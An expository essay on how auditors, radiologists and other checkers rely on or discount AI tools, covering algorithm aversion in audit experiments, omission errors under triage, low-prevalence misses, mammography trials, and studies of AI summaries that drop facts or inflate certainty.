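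Sánchez also describes a trial with the opposite problem. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for physicians who could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 92 percent. The physicians who had GPT-4 may have asked it the wrong questions, or they may have received good answers and not believed them.

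### Siding with the client against the machine

Before accounting researchers studied algorithm aversion, others had found it in several kinds of forecasting. People gave the same stock-price forecast less weight when they thought a computer model had produced it. In another experiment, people predicting students' performance preferred their own predictions to an algorithm's, even after feedback showed that the algorithm was more accurate.

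Discounting evidence from AI in an audit can help the client. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's estimate when the evidence against it came from their own firm's AI than when it came from a human specialist. An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average.

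Each senior read about a bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans that borrowers will not repay. If the property behind a loan is worth more, the bank can recover more from a borrower who defaults, so it can set aside less and report a higher profit. Property prices had risen since the last appraisals, and the bank and the audit firm agreed the values needed updating. The audit firm used three price indices to update them, but the bank used only the two that gave the most favorable values. By the audit firm's figures, the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank was confident in its method and preferred not to change anything.

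The audit firm's evidence came from either its in-house specialists or an AI system called Amadeus. The researchers described both sources' accuracy and reliability identically and told participants that the firm approved of the source. They also varied how the bank had updated its property values. In one version, loan officers and credit analysts used their judgment and a variety of methods. In the other, the bank used a fixed procedure to apply detailed market data to every loan. Each senior then recommended a correction.

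| How the bank updated its property values | Average correction, human specialist | Average correction, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judgment | $22.13 million | $19.94 million |
| Fixed procedure | $19.81 million | $11.20 million |

When the bank used a fixed procedure, seniors proposed 40 percent of the full correction if they heard from the AI and 71 percent if they heard from the specialists. When the bank relied on its staff's judgment, whether seniors heard from the AI or the specialists made no significant difference. The fixed procedure gave little protection against bias, although it looked more objective, because the bank had chosen which indices to use and changing one would change the value of every property.

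Seniors thought the bank's evidence was better when it came from the fixed procedure, whether their own firm's evidence came from human specialists or from the AI. But this led them to make smaller corrections only when their firm's opposing evidence came from the AI. When asked on a seven-point scale how credible their firm considered each source, participants gave the AI 5.61 and the specialists 5.92, a difference that was not significant, so they had not simply concluded that the firm distrusted the AI.

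It is somewhat uncertain how much the bank's method matters, because the result depends on leaving out 29 people who could not correctly say which source or method they had read about. When the researchers included everyone, they could no longer show statistically that the method's effect differed between the AI and the human specialists. Leaving those people out is defensible, since people who misread the case would make a real effect harder to detect.

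### What makes auditors rely more on an AI

Auditors may discount an AI because they can't see how it reached its answer. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) gave 98 audit managers a case about an insurer's reserve for future claims. The insurer expected people to drive 16 percent less than in the past, and so to have fewer accidents. The audit firm's source, which was a human for some managers and an AI for others, expected only a 10 percent drop, which implied that the reserve was $28 million too small. Some managers received a memo that briefly outlined the source's assumptions, and others received one that also had a section on the factors behind its driving forecast.

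With the brief memo, managers proposed an average correction of $12.76 million if the memo came from the AI and $19.20 million if it came from a human specialist. With the detailed memo, the AI's disadvantage disappeared: the averages were $16.66 million for the AI and $15.74 million for the specialist. The researchers argue that this happened because people rely on simple cues, such as whether a source is human, when they have little to think about, but judge the evidence itself when they have more to examine.

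But the detail did not make managers tougher on the insurer overall. Averaged across the two sources, the correction was about $16.0 million with the brief memo and $16.2 million with the detailed one. With the detailed memo, managers seemed to trust the AI more and the human specialist less, although neither change was significant at the usual level. Managers who saw the brief memo may have trusted the human specialist more than its contents justified.

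A description of what an AI can do may matter as much as an explanation of its answer. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, asked 100 auditors to judge an oil and gas company's valuation of a drilling patent. The company had already reduced the patent's value by $13.2 million. The audit firm's software predicted slower growth, which implied a further loss of $10.5 million. Some auditors read that the software's algorithms adapted to new data, while others read that they stayed fixed. The auditors also saw natural gas price forecasts that either moved steadily or swung widely and disagreed with one another.

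When the forecasts were highly uncertain, auditors proposed an average correction of $6.59 million with the learning software and $4.97 million with the static software. This difference fell just short of the usual level of significance, even on a lenient test for an effect only in the direction the researchers had predicted. When the forecasts were less uncertain, the averages were $5.74 million and $6.73 million, respectively, and the difference was not significant. Together, the four averages supported the researchers' prediction that auditors would favor learning software more as uncertainty rose.

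They found the same pattern in a second experiment with 145 people who had business or economics degrees. Participants played a company manager and estimated the patent's value themselves before seeing the software's figure, which the researchers always set 20 percent lower. They measured how far each person moved toward that figure:

weight of advice = (initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − software's estimate)

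A manager who started at $10 million, was advised $8 million and settled on $9 million would have given the advice a weight of 0.5. When uncertainty was high, participants gave more weight to the learning software than to the static software.

Some practitioners had expected people to distrust learning algorithms more, because their workings are harder to follow and document. In Gies Business' *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (2025), Ulla's lesson for accounting firms is that how they describe a system's abilities affects how much people rely on it. This is useful but a little worrying, since the participants relied on the software more because of a description, without ever seeing it learn anything.

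Firms could also give auditors a say in what the AI produces. People who can change a machine's prediction rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, according to *Tomorrow's auditor thinks slow*, an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales. Ivy College of Business' *Control Issues* introduces a paper by Commerford, Kathryn Holmstrom and three other researchers on how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI. In the bank case, an auditor who had chosen one of the AI's price indices might defend its answer more firmly against the bank, even if her choice had made that answer wrong.

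### Auditors who feel out of date

*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors who seem to distrust AI may be protecting their self-image. Its two experiments involved highly experienced auditors, who tended to rank analytical thinking among their strongest skills and data analytics and IT among their weakest. If a firm keeps telling these auditors that digital skills are the future, advice that relies on AI may remind them of the skills they lack.

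Moone (2026), in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, reports that the researchers recruited participants from major audit firms in the Netherlands and had them complete the experiments on paper and in person to avoid distractions. Some auditors wrote about their weakest professional skill, and others wrote about their strongest, which psychologists call self-affirmation. All of them then assessed the discount rate a client had used to value an asset. A discount rate converts future income into today's value, and a lower rate gives a higher value. The client's rate was aggressive, and a human valuation specialist said so in every version of the case. The versions differed only in how heavily he had relied on AI.

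Auditors who had written about their weakest skill gave his advice less weight when he had relied more on AI. They also thought him less competent, although his qualifications and conclusion were the same. This effect disappeared among auditors who had written about their strongest skill. In the second experiment, a third group wrote about their commute to work. Auditors who had written about their strongest skill gave AI-reliant advice more weight than the commute group did, so the difference between the first two groups was not due only to the discouraging effect of writing about a weakness.

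The experiments by Peecher and colleagues support the claim that auditors' feelings about their own skills affect how much weight they give to advice that relies on AI. This is narrower than the researchers' conclusion that the aversion was not about the technology itself. Commerford and Holman removed the AI's disadvantage by adding detail to a memo, without doing anything to raise the managers' self-regard, so a lack of information probably explains some of the aversion too. The adviser in the Dutch experiments was always a person, so the results show that relying on AI can damage a human expert's credibility. Auditors might respond differently to an AI that advised them directly.

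### Whom the auditor ends up doubting

Auditors in Peters's study doubted a machine less than a colleague, while those in Commerford's study were more doubtful of a machine than of a human specialist. Auditors have a duty to be skeptical of managers' claims, so whether doubting a machine shows that skepticism depends on whether the machine's output supports those claims. The two results may therefore be compatible.

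| | She follows the tool | She discounts the tool |
|---|---|---|
| The tool supports the client's figure | She accepts the figure | She keeps questioning the figure |
| The tool contradicts the client's figure | She challenges the figure | She accepts the figure |

In the bank case, an auditor who distrusted Amadeus was in effect trusting the bank. Peecher and colleagues found that auditors who discounted the specialist's advice accepted more aggressive estimates, and they likewise interpret this as defensiveness making the auditors less skeptical. On this view, Peters's result and Commerford's are compatible, because a client with something to hide could benefit in both cases.

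This explains the consequences of trusting or distrusting a tool, but it doesn't predict whether an auditor will trust it. The kind of task may be part of the reason. People may trust machines with structured tasks like Peters's but prefer a person for tasks that require judgment, such as valuing loans and patents. That doesn't fully explain the bank experiment, though. The AI did the same work in both versions of the case, but auditors discounted it only when the bank had followed a fixed procedure.

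Auditors might also prefer whichever answer saves them trouble, accepting an AI's all-clear but looking for a reason to dismiss its objection, since a correction means an argument with the client. This explanation fits the fixed-procedure version of the bank case, but when the bank had relied on its staff's judgment, auditors challenged it about as strongly on the AI's evidence as on the specialists'. The explanation fits the mammogram results even less well, because the inexperienced radiologists were more likely than their colleagues to follow the supposed AI when it wrongly rated a mammogram as more suspicious, and a higher rating can mean more tests.

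The bank experiment suggests a more limited explanation. Auditors may mildly doubt machines but act on that doubt only when the client offers a respectable alternative, as a bank does when it values its loans with a uniform procedure and market data rather than leaving valuations to its loan officers. The insurance case fits this explanation if the AI's brief memo gave managers too little to weigh against the insurer's forecast. The patent case fits less well, because auditors seemed to trust the static software less when the forecasts disagreed, even though the disagreement gave the company's own figure no extra support. Doubting static software in a volatile market may also be sensible, even when the doubt helps the client.

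In another experiment, auditors became more lenient toward a client even though the tool had not supported the client's position. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes how 84 auditors assessed the value of a client's business unit. The researchers had planted errors in the case that made the value too high. They told some auditors that the partner thought earlier audits had been too skeptical, and others that he thought they had not been skeptical enough. They also described an analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market. When the partner wanted less skepticism, auditors who were told the tool was more sophisticated gave more weight to evidence for the client's figure. The tool's reputation had no such effect when he wanted more skepticism. The table doesn't account for this result, because it came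 from the partner's preference and the tool's prestige.

The audit experiments also didn't test how auditors respond to AI advice that wrongly clears the client. In the studies by Commerford and colleagues and by Peecher and colleagues, the advice always contradicted the client, and the researchers presented it as reliable. Detailed memos and self-affirmation might therefore make auditors more willing to accept wrong advice as well as right advice, and a persuasive account of the wrong factors could be worse than a brief memo. A fuller experiment would give auditors the same conclusion from either an AI or a human specialist. The conclusion would support the client in some cases and contradict it in others, and it would be wrong in some of each.

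Counterarguing needs the same test. An auditor who has practiced finding reasons why a claim might be wrong may use the skill to question a tool's all-clear, as Peters hoped. She could just as easily use it to question a correct warning, and the client's finance director could give her more reasons to doubt it.

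## Missing what the tool did not flag

When a tool does triage, it can miss a problem without giving the reviewer a wrong answer to question. If the software sends the auditor 150 invoices and the consultancy's twelve are not among them, she knows only that other invoices scored higher for risk, which is true. She could study all 150, reject every weak explanation from the client, and still make an omission error because the tool didn't flag the twelve. Practice in finding reasons why a claim might be wrong won't help her here unless she thinks to ask about the invoices she didn't receive.

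### Reading 500 items instead of 10,000

In an invented example, a firm has 10,000 items to check, and 100 of them are faulty. Reviewers who read every item catch 75 percent of the faults and miss 25. The firm buys an AI that flags 500 items, including 80 of the faulty ones. A reviewer who reads only those 500 can spend more time on each, and she catches 90 percent of the 80, or 72. The firm now misses 28 faults, because she passes 8 of the faulty items she reads and nobody reads the other 20.

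| What people read | Faults caught | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 items, without the AI | 75 | 25 |
| Only the 500 flagged items | 72 | 28 |
| The flagged items carefully, the rest lightly | 77 | 23 |
| The flagged items carefully, the rest as people did before | 87 | 13 |

The firm may think this worthwhile, since its staff read a twentieth as much and let only three more faults through. If the AI had flagged 84 of the faulty items, the reviewer would have done as well as before.

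The third row assumes that a light look at the other 9,500 items finds five of the 20 unflagged faults. Finding four would be enough to beat the old method. But at ten seconds an item, the light look takes more than 26 hours. The reviewer finds about one fault in every seven flagged items she reads, compared with one in every 1,900 unflagged items, so a manager who needs to save time will probably cut the light look first.

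After that, the firm's records will show 500 items reviewed and 72 faults corrected. Unless somebody samples the unflagged items, the firm can't tell whether they contain 20 faults or 200. The same is true of a system that sends people only the AI answers it is least confident in.

### When two layers of checking multiply

Auditors have a formula for combining several chances to stop a misstatement, called the audit risk model:

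audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that a material misstatement is still in the accounts when the auditor approves them. Inherent risk is the chance that the misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls, such as a director's signature on large bills, fail to stop it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. Suppose an auditor puts inherent risk at 50 percent and control risk at 40 percent, and will accept an audit risk of 5 percent. She then needs tests with a detection risk of at most 25 percent, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05.

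It is tempting to treat a tool and a reviewer the same way. The AI in the example misses 20 percent of faults and people miss 25 percent, so together they would seem to miss 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 percent. But that holds only if the reviewer examines everything and is no more likely than usual to miss a fault that the AI missed. (It also counts every flagged fault as caught, although the reviewer in the example passed eight of them.) The correct calculation is

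chance that both miss = chance that the tool misses × chance that the person misses what the tool missed

If nobody reads the unflagged items, the last term is 100 percent and the product is 20 percent. Detection risk in the audit risk model is conditional in the same way, because it is the chance that an auditor misses a misstatement that has already got past the company's controls. A manager who forged a director's signature to get past those controls has probably also forged the invoice the auditor would check.

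People and tools also tend to miss the same things when both examine everything. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested an AI on old mammograms from 1,254 women whose cancers had since been diagnosed. Radiologists had found 949 of the cancers at screening. The other 305 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and gave its highest score to 92.7 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found, but to only 40 percent of the interval cancers. If the AI's misses had been independent of the radiologists', the two figures would have been about the same. The comparison exaggerates the overlap, because some interval cancers were not yet visible at screening.

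A better tool may not reduce the overlap between what it misses and what people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial AI on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the figure stayed at about 45 percent.

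A person's second look is not independent of her first either. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. On some displays, they missed the same target both times no more often than chance predicted, but on others they did so 12.8 percent of the time, almost twice the 6.8 percent that chance predicted. The figure of 87 faults caught in the table's last row is therefore probably too high, since the 20 faults that the AI missed are likely to be harder to spot than average.

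### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People can also miss what a tool missed even when the evidence is on the screen in front of them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system detected most of the malfunctions, and they had to catch the rest. The share that the system detected stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were catching far fewer of its misses than people with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the misses very efficiently with either system.

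*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version with 24 adults in more detail. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The system detected 14 of them at its high setting and 9 at its low setting, which left 2 or 7 for the person to catch. When the system missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, but the needle on the relevant meter visibly shifted. After the first 40 minutes, people with the variable system caught more than 80 percent of its misses, while the detection rate of people with a constant system stayed low. When the researchers turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes, people who had used the constant system improved but still did not catch up with the others.

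Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here, because the researchers had told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel. An operator who follows that instruction will miss some malfunctions without being complacent. But both groups had the same instruction, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The failure rate doesn't explain it either. Under the rule for checking, people whose system missed 7 of 16 malfunctions should have watched more closely than people whose system missed 2, yet among those with a constant system, there was no significant difference in performance. With so few participants, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Still, the result suggests that people stop watching a tool that behaves predictably, even when it misses many malfunctions.

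Those experiments had no group that worked without automation throughout. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with such a group. She gave 80 students a similar simulation with 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that told them when an event occurred and what to do. The aid did not flag six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges never did.

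| What the aid did | Average handled correctly, with the aid | Average handled correctly, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| No prompt (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Wrong prompt (6 events) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The last figure in the third row follows from the totals. In the second row, Skitka counted any response as noticing the event, so it is easier to score well there than in the first row.

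Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Overconfidence in the aid doesn't seem to be the reason. Students relied on it instead of looking for themselves even though they underestimated its reliability, guessing on average that it had flagged 81 percent of events when it had flagged 94 percent.

Overall, though, the students with the aid did better. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost 6 on the 12 where it failed. This is easy to miss in the abstract of the published version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), *Does automation bias decision-making?*, which reports that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. That result comes from the 12 events where the aid failed.

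### When faults are rare

Triage changes how often a reviewer can expect to find a fault. In the example with 10,000 items, one in 100 was faulty before triage. After triage, about one in six flagged items is faulty, compared with one in 475 unflagged items. This matters because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear.

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues brought this problem into laboratory research on visual search. In a typical experiment, participants look through a series of crowded displays, such as sets of Ls that may include a T or X-rays of bags that may contain a knife, and report whether the target is there. The researchers vary only how often the target appears. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10 percent to between 30 and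 40 percent. Radiologists and airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which targets appeared in 1 to 30 percent of displays with one in which they appeared in about half. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell targets from other objects, but it made people much less willing to report a target, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. The hypothetical reviewer who began working with an AI became less willing to report in the same way.

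The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which often means that weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified. The shift was larger when participants learned after every display whether they had been right. People who are repeatedly told they were right to report nothing come to expect nothing. Auditors seldom get such prompt feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on them.

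Researchers also disagree about how easily these misses can be reduced. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and argues that misses in such searches are easy to reduce if people can correct a hasty response. An auditor can usually reopen a file, so her work may be closer to this kind of search. But in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several attempts to make people search more thoroughly that did not eliminate the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Adding displays with known targets helped, but mostly with targets that resembled the added ones.

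People seem to track how rare each kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players had to spot 78 illegal items. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An invented consultancy that bills just under the signature limit is probably one of these very rare items, even for an auditor who finds misdated invoices every week. The example's figure of a quarter of unflagged faults found by the light look therefore seems a reasonable guess, though the evidence comes from a game.

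### Fraud checklists

Auditors used paper checklists for a kind of triage long before they had AI. A fraud checklist names the red flags an auditor should look for, such as a domineering chief executive or frequent changes of lawyer. It can't include every red flag, and a company with none of the listed ones isn't necessarily honest.

In 1989 the accounting researcher Karen Pincus published an experiment in which some auditors assessed the risk of fraud with a red-flag questionnaire and others without one. Those with the questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform set of warning signs. But when the case described a company where fraud had occurred, they did worse than those without it.

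Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a fraud that the US securities regulator had prosecuted. Auditors with a standard risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. Auditors with a standard audit program, which is a list of tests to perform, planned tests that a panel of experts would have considered less effective at finding the fraud than the tests that auditors without the program devised.

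Every auditor had the whole case to read, so the checklists didn't hide any information. Auditors may have felt they had finished once they had answered every question on the list. Or a bad answer may have seemed less serious among many clean ones than it would have alone. Neither experiment shows which explanation is right, because both measured auditors' overall ratings and plans, not whether they noticed particular signs that the list left out. The experiments show that a list can make auditors less alert to fraud, but not that auditors miss whatever isn't on it.

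An American auditing standard on fraud addressed the same worry. According to the Journal of Accountancy, one of its purposes was to discourage a "checklist mentality" and make auditors consider each company's circumstances.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In a large trial with real patients, triage did not make people miss more, though the evidence above might suggest it would. Sánchez, who found that the evidence of harm from medical AI is weak, counts breast screening among the areas with the best evidence of benefit.

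*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms. In the other kind, an AI first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University's account of the trial. The table adds group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and the rate of cancers found at screening from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review.

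| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with the AI detected more of the cancers than those without it and raised no more false alarms. They also did 44.2 percent less reading, about the reduction expected if one examination in nine had two readers and the rest had one.

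The 80.5 percent is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). Most of the improvement came from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women that radiologists found at screening. Interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been discovered in the two years after screening. Finding them early may still have helped the women, but the trial's evidence that AI-supported reading finds more cancers is firmer than its evidence that fewer are missed.

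A person still read the low-risk examinations because a low score did not rule out cancer. In the Norwegian comparison, the older of the two AI versions, which the trial also used, gave its highest score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found. The rest, roughly one in eight, scored 9 or lower. At that rate, if no one had read the low-risk examinations, the trial would have missed about 0.8 of the 6.4 cancers it found per 1,000 women, more than half of the 1.4 that the program gained.

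A lower cutoff would miss fewer cancers. In the Norwegian study of 1,254 cancers, if radiologists had not read examinations scored 1 to 5, they would have skipped 54 percent of examinations and missed only 1.6 percent of the cancers they had found. The skipped examinations would also have included 24.3 percent of the interval cancers. Radiologists had not found those at screening, so the immediate loss would be small, but nobody would get another chance to spot the ones visible on the images.

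The Swedish trial is a counterexample to the claim that triage makes people miss more, but not to the arithmetic of unread items. Radiologists still looked at every examination, as in the third row of the 10,000-item table rather than the second. The AI both sorted the examinations and marked the images, so the trial can't show how much the sorting contributed. It also measured totals, so it can't show whether radiologists overlooked some cancers in low-scoring examinations that they would have found without the score. This can happen even when the total improves, as it did with Skitka's students, who did better overall but missed more of what the aid did not flag.

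Another arrangement avoids that danger by hiding the AI's score from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the examination went to a group discussion even when both radiologists had passed it. This arrangement found more cancers than two radiologists did alone, but both radiologists still have to read every examination.

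In the same trial, the AI alone detected 98 percent as many cancers as two radiologists, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Screening programs may therefore eventually have good reason to leave some examinations unread by radiologists. They could find out if this was a mistake, because a missed cancer usually produces symptoms and the program can count it, whereas an invoice that no auditor read may never be looked at again.

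## Judging from a summary or a verdict instead of the evidence

A tool's summary can draw on every item of evidence, but the checker no longer reads the items themselves. The software's two-page account of spending was accurate, but nothing in it gave the auditor a reason to open the consultancy's invoices.

### Facts left out

A summary has to leave things out, and even an evenhanded selection can hide a problem. Suppose a junior auditor records 40 observations about how a company controls its spending, 36 of them reassuring and 4 worrying. A ten-line summary in the same proportions has nine reassuring lines and one worrying line. Its reader will probably take the one worrying observation for an isolated lapse, when reading all four might have shown that they concern the same manager.

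Auditors can make this mistake without any software. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos*, gave auditors a case based on a real client that had suffered a fraud, and asked them to judge how well the company's control environment would prevent fraud. Some auditors wrote a memo supporting their conclusion, some wrote a balanced memo, and others wrote a component memo, which noted the important positive and negative evidence on each component of the task. The component group rated the company as better protected against fraud than the other two groups did. Most of the evidence was positive, and the researchers think the component memo drew attention to a larger share of it. The type of memo also affected the judgments of the auditors who reviewed the work. A company can have mostly good controls and still suffer fraud, so a fair list of its features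 may reassure an auditor when it shouldn't.

The best AI models now seem more likely to omit a fact than to invent one. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models on questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. The two larger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave 75 answers with no false or distorted statements. But they left out more than the two smaller models did, and all four tended to leave out the same things. A checker who compared two models' summaries might therefore find that they agreed and not notice what both had left out.

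### Qualifications dropped

A summary can also keep a finding but omit its limits. If a junior writes "we found no exceptions in the 25 payments we tested" and the summary reads "payments are properly approved", a claim about 25 payments has become a claim about all of them.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries that ten AI models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. (Uwe Peters is a philosopher, not the accounting researcher who studied automated audit tools.) They counted a conclusion as broad if it described people in general rather than the study's participants, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. Summaries of abstracts had twice the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the abstracts themselves. Three of the newer models,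 DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, broadened the original in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the instructions and the text. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Broad conclusions became more common when the prompt included an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

For some of the articles, the researchers also had summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries as in the expert ones. The researchers did not check whether the evidence justified the broader claims, so this figure doesn't measure how often the AI summaries were wrong, and a broader claim that differs only in tense may not mislead anyone. The newest models in the comparison date from early 2025.

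Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested later models on the related problem of whether they preserve a text's degree of certainty when they rewrite it. When asked to rewrite a one-sentence scientific finding for a newspaper, GPT-5.4 changed the finding's degree of certainty in 46 percent of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70 percent. Journalists writing about the same findings changed it in 24 percent of cases, although they had not been given the same instructions. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

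Checkers usually need summaries of whole documents, where the changes were less frequent. Belem and colleagues ran five smaller models on 500 academic abstracts and 800 radiology reports, with tasks that included summarizing. The models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims in the abstracts, and raised it at least three times as often as they lowered it. They changed only 2 to 5 percent of the claims in the radiology reports. Another AI model judged which version sounded more certain. Its judgments on single sentences matched the average judgment of a group of people fairly well, but the people agreed only weakly with one another, so many of the changes must be slight.

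Even slight changes in certainty can add up when a summary is summarized again. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased single sentences from radiology reports, 20 percent became more certain after one paraphrase, and 40 percent were more certain after the model had paraphrased its own output five times. In an audit, a junior's notes might similarly become a summary for the senior and then a shorter one for the partner. Telling the models to preserve certainty when rewriting scientific findings made increases and decreases about equally common, but the certainty of about 40 percent of the findings still changed.

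The same problem appears in everyday products that answer questions about the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed answers about current affairs from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the European Broadcasting Union's report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). They found that 45 percent of answers had at least one significant problem. In 31 percent the attribution to sources was missing, misleading or wrong, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 percent since an earlier BBC study.

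### How often people open the sources

A reader can make up for most of these losses by opening the source, and many AI products provide links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people follow them, using the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a source it cited in about 1 percent of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for the wording of the searches and individual habits, though they can't rule out that Google shows summaries for questions that need less follow-up.

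ChatGPT also sends few people to other sites. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, used desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. Some of the ChatGPT sessions had no sources to open, because the person wanted help with a letter or the model answered without searching the web. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study in which references were supplied. ChatGPT users clicked on a reference about 12 percent of the time and hovered over one about 22 percent of the time, the highest rates of any system tested.

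People report more checking than these records show. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a survey about a company's human resources tool, 48 percent of respondents said they clicked the sources behind AI answers sometimes or often. The self-reports and the browsing records can both be accurate, because the 
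self-reports are counted by person and the records by visit. For example, someone who opens one source in fifty can truthfully say she sometimes clicks.

Most people in the browsing studies were looking something up for themselves. Under the rule for checking, it makes sense not to verify the running time of a film, so the 1 percent is a poor estimate of how often an auditor with a legal duty would open a client's minutes. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror, and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked and others never did. More worryingly, whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes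 they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer in front of them.

A link may reassure people who never open it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people were more confident in their own answers when an AI's response came with sources. If an audit firm adds references to its summaries, staff who don't open the references could therefore become more trusting without being better informed.

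### Starting from somebody else's conclusion

Even a checker who opens the source may be influenced by the summary she has already read. Anchoring is the tendency for a judgment to stay close to the first figure or opinion a person sees. Suppose an auditor working from the records alone would set a reserve for unpaid bills at £3 million. If she first reads that £2 million is about right, she might settle on £2.3 million. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. If the auditor has read that a large customer will pay, she may look up its past payments, which were prompt, and not search for news that it has lost its biggest contract.

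Because of confirmation bias, looking something up can make people more likely to believe a falsehood. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which people who searched online about false or misleading news articles were 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate them as true.

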